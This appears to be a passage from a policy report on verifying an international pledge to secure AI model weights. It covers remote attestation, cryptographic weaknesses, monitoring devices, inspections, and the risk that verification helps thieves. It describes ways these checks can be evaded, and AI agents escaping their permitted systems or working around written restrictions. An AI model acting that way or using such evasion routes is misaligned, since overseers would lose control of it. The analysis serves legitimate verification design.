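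The hash also can't be used to judge the program's quality. If both governments approved a program with a security flaw, every report would correctly show that the flawed program was running. The hardware measures software at launch, so an intruder could take over the program later without changing the report.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who controlled its signing keys could certify a fake chip. Chinese officials, who already suspect backdoors in Nvidia's products, would have to trust an American company that must obey American law, and American officials would have to trust Huawei. Baker and colleagues judge that checks built into AI chips could offer the clearest view of what the chips do, but also face the most severe security problems. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. Manufacturers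 often cannot repair flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Finally, attestation depends on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

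The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the signatures used in attestation. Intel and Nvidia chips currently sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures, which are older than the post-quantum standards. Anyone who could calculate a chip's secret key from its public key could sign a report for software that never ran. In January, Brundage and colleagues had listed unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography among the few things that even their highest level of audit could not detect.

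The two companies told the US government about the discovery first and are withholding their methods. This is sensible, because publishing the methods would help attackers, but it gives Beijing reason to think that Washington knows about flaws China has not found. Chinese officials would therefore have good grounds to reject attestation based on older signatures.

The two governments could require post-quantum signatures, but these newer methods can fail too. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a Claude model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was using it. It would be safer to sign every report with two mathematically unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both, much as an accident has to defeat two strong links to arm a warhead.

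### Devices that both sides trust

Governments could check a pledge without relying on a rival's AI chips by attaching separate devices to them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors, which would take measurements such as power use. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the developer had declared. Both sides could agree on one simple design for the devices and dismantle a random sample of them to look for hidden parts.

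These devices can work with existing chips, but nobody has yet built a complete system. The strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the AI chips, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could circumvent checks inside or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. For now they consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence more readily available, though they do not know how reliable these would be.

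Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about the medium term. They think detailed regulation of data center computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think the sharing of knowledge about AI risks can already be verified, if the government sharing it can tolerate the risk of misuse.

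One proposal combines special hardware in ordinary data centers with a separate data center that both countries oversee. A developer's computers would record fingerprints of their data as they worked. Later the developer would bring the data to the shared center, where the fingerprints would show whether anyone had altered it. A program both countries had agreed on would then test the data and release only the result. The two countries could use the same approach to check safeguards. For example, the program could read a developer's entire log of copied weights and report whether two people had approved every copy, without revealing their names or where the copies went. But it could not detect a copy that the log omitted.

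Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on keeping monitored chips within the rules than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Of these three tasks, they expect finding hidden chips to become impractical first, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Finding the chips that run stolen weights is already impractical, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A pledge on weight security therefore can't rely on finding every stolen copy and has to focus on preventing theft.

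*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could test verification methods for later AI agreements on a smaller problem, checking where exported chips go. One proposed check, in which accredited auditors confirm that exporters have vetted their customers, is relatively established and not invasive. But Chinese officials may be reluctant to join an experiment that helps enforce American export controls.

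### Would checking help the thieves?

The main objection to these checks is that a country that shows a rival how its safeguards work helps the rival get past them. American officials refused to explain permissive action links to China for much the same reason. The danger is greater for AI because, of all the likely thieves, the rival government is the most capable. An audit report that lists 10 failed controls would help it plan a theft.

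Neutral inspectors could keep the details from the rival's officials, but the rival's spies could still try to get them from the inspectors. If inspectors reported a pass or fail for each of 200 controls, the rival would also learn where to attack. A single overall result would reveal much less, though the rival would still learn that a developer who failed was a promising target. Inspectors could give developers time to make repairs before reporting a failure, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

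Inspectors could also check outcomes instead of designs. They can measure how much data leaves a building, or commission an attack and report whether it succeeded, without explaining how the defenses work. This avoids approving a design that looks impressive but fails in practice. But it works only for safeguards with measurable results, which excludes most staff vetting.

Harack proposes replacing human inspectors with code. Both sides can read a program before it runs and confirm that it releases only an agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers everything they see. The checker can also keep the test questions secret, so a developer cannot prepare a model just to pass them. But Harack acknowledges that companies did not design today's confidential computing to withstand attacks by the United States or China. He would trust it for commercial models but not for state secrets. The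 weights of the most capable unreleased models are probably closer to state secrets, and running a rival's test program beside them would add a new way to attack them.

The objection is strongest against revealing how a company has configured the defenses against states that SL4 and SL5 require. It is much weaker at SL3. RAND has already published the list of measures, so a thief learns little from hearing that a company requires two people to approve each copy. Governments have also accepted greater risks for verification. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, although this could have helped either side choose targets. Rival governments could therefore reasonably exchange auditors' conclusions about basic security while refusing to let each other's officials examine their strongest defenses.

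### Matching checks to the draft clauses

A method is useful only if the pledge contains a clause it can check. The table matches the methods to the three draft clauses: the 1971 wording, the minimum standard for listed models, and the regular exchange of information.

| Method | Ready? | 1971 wording | Minimum standard | Regular exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Yes | Some evidence of good faith | Weak evidence | Something to compare with each description |
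| Official declarations | Yes | A starting point for judging "maintain" | The list of models | The duty itself |
| Each side's own testers | Yes | Little use | Limits on agents that use public models | Could contribute to the descriptions |
| Whistleblowers | Only with legal protection | Could reveal that a government had dropped a safeguard | Everyday rules, such as two-person approval | False descriptions and unreported incidents |
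| Intelligence | Yes | Private reassurance | Models missing from the list | Unreported incidents |
| Independent auditors | Basic audits only | No standard to audit against | Best fit for copying rules and logs | Could confirm the descriptions |
| Neutral body | In years | Little use | Could judge both sides by one standard | Could collect the descriptions |
| Visits to data centers | Technically | Little use | Limits on outgoing data and access to rooms | Not necessary |
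| Remote attestation | In part | Little use | Software for logging and for restricting agents | Not necessary |
| Jointly trusted devices | In years | Little use | Copying logs and limits on outgoing data | Not necessary |

The 1971 wording is the hardest to check because each government decides what is necessary, so an auditor would have no standard to judge it by. The main exception is the duty to "maintain" existing arrangements. If each government declared its safeguards when it signed, the other could later ask whether it had dropped any.

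Auditors and inspectors would have the most to check under the minimum standard. Auditors could check that two people approve copies and that logs exist, while attestation could show that the logging software was running. Checking paragraph (c), on agents, requires tests in which someone tries to make an agent leave its permitted systems, because an agent might find ways around a written restriction. No method can reliably show that the list of models is complete. Whistleblowers and intelligence might reveal an omission, but remote attestation would not, because a developer could run a secret model on chips that nobody was checking.

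Each government would have to report incidents that happened in the other's country, so the regular exchange of information would let each learn something about the other's honesty without entering its buildings. Suppose Chinese investigators can detect and correctly trace 30% of intrusions by American companies' agents. If Washington concealed five such incidents, the chance that China would miss all of them would be 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it would probably discover at least one. Washington could reduce that risk by concealing only the hardest incidents to trace. The duty to report stolen weights has no comparable check, because the victim's country must report the theft and the thief has every reason to keep quiet.
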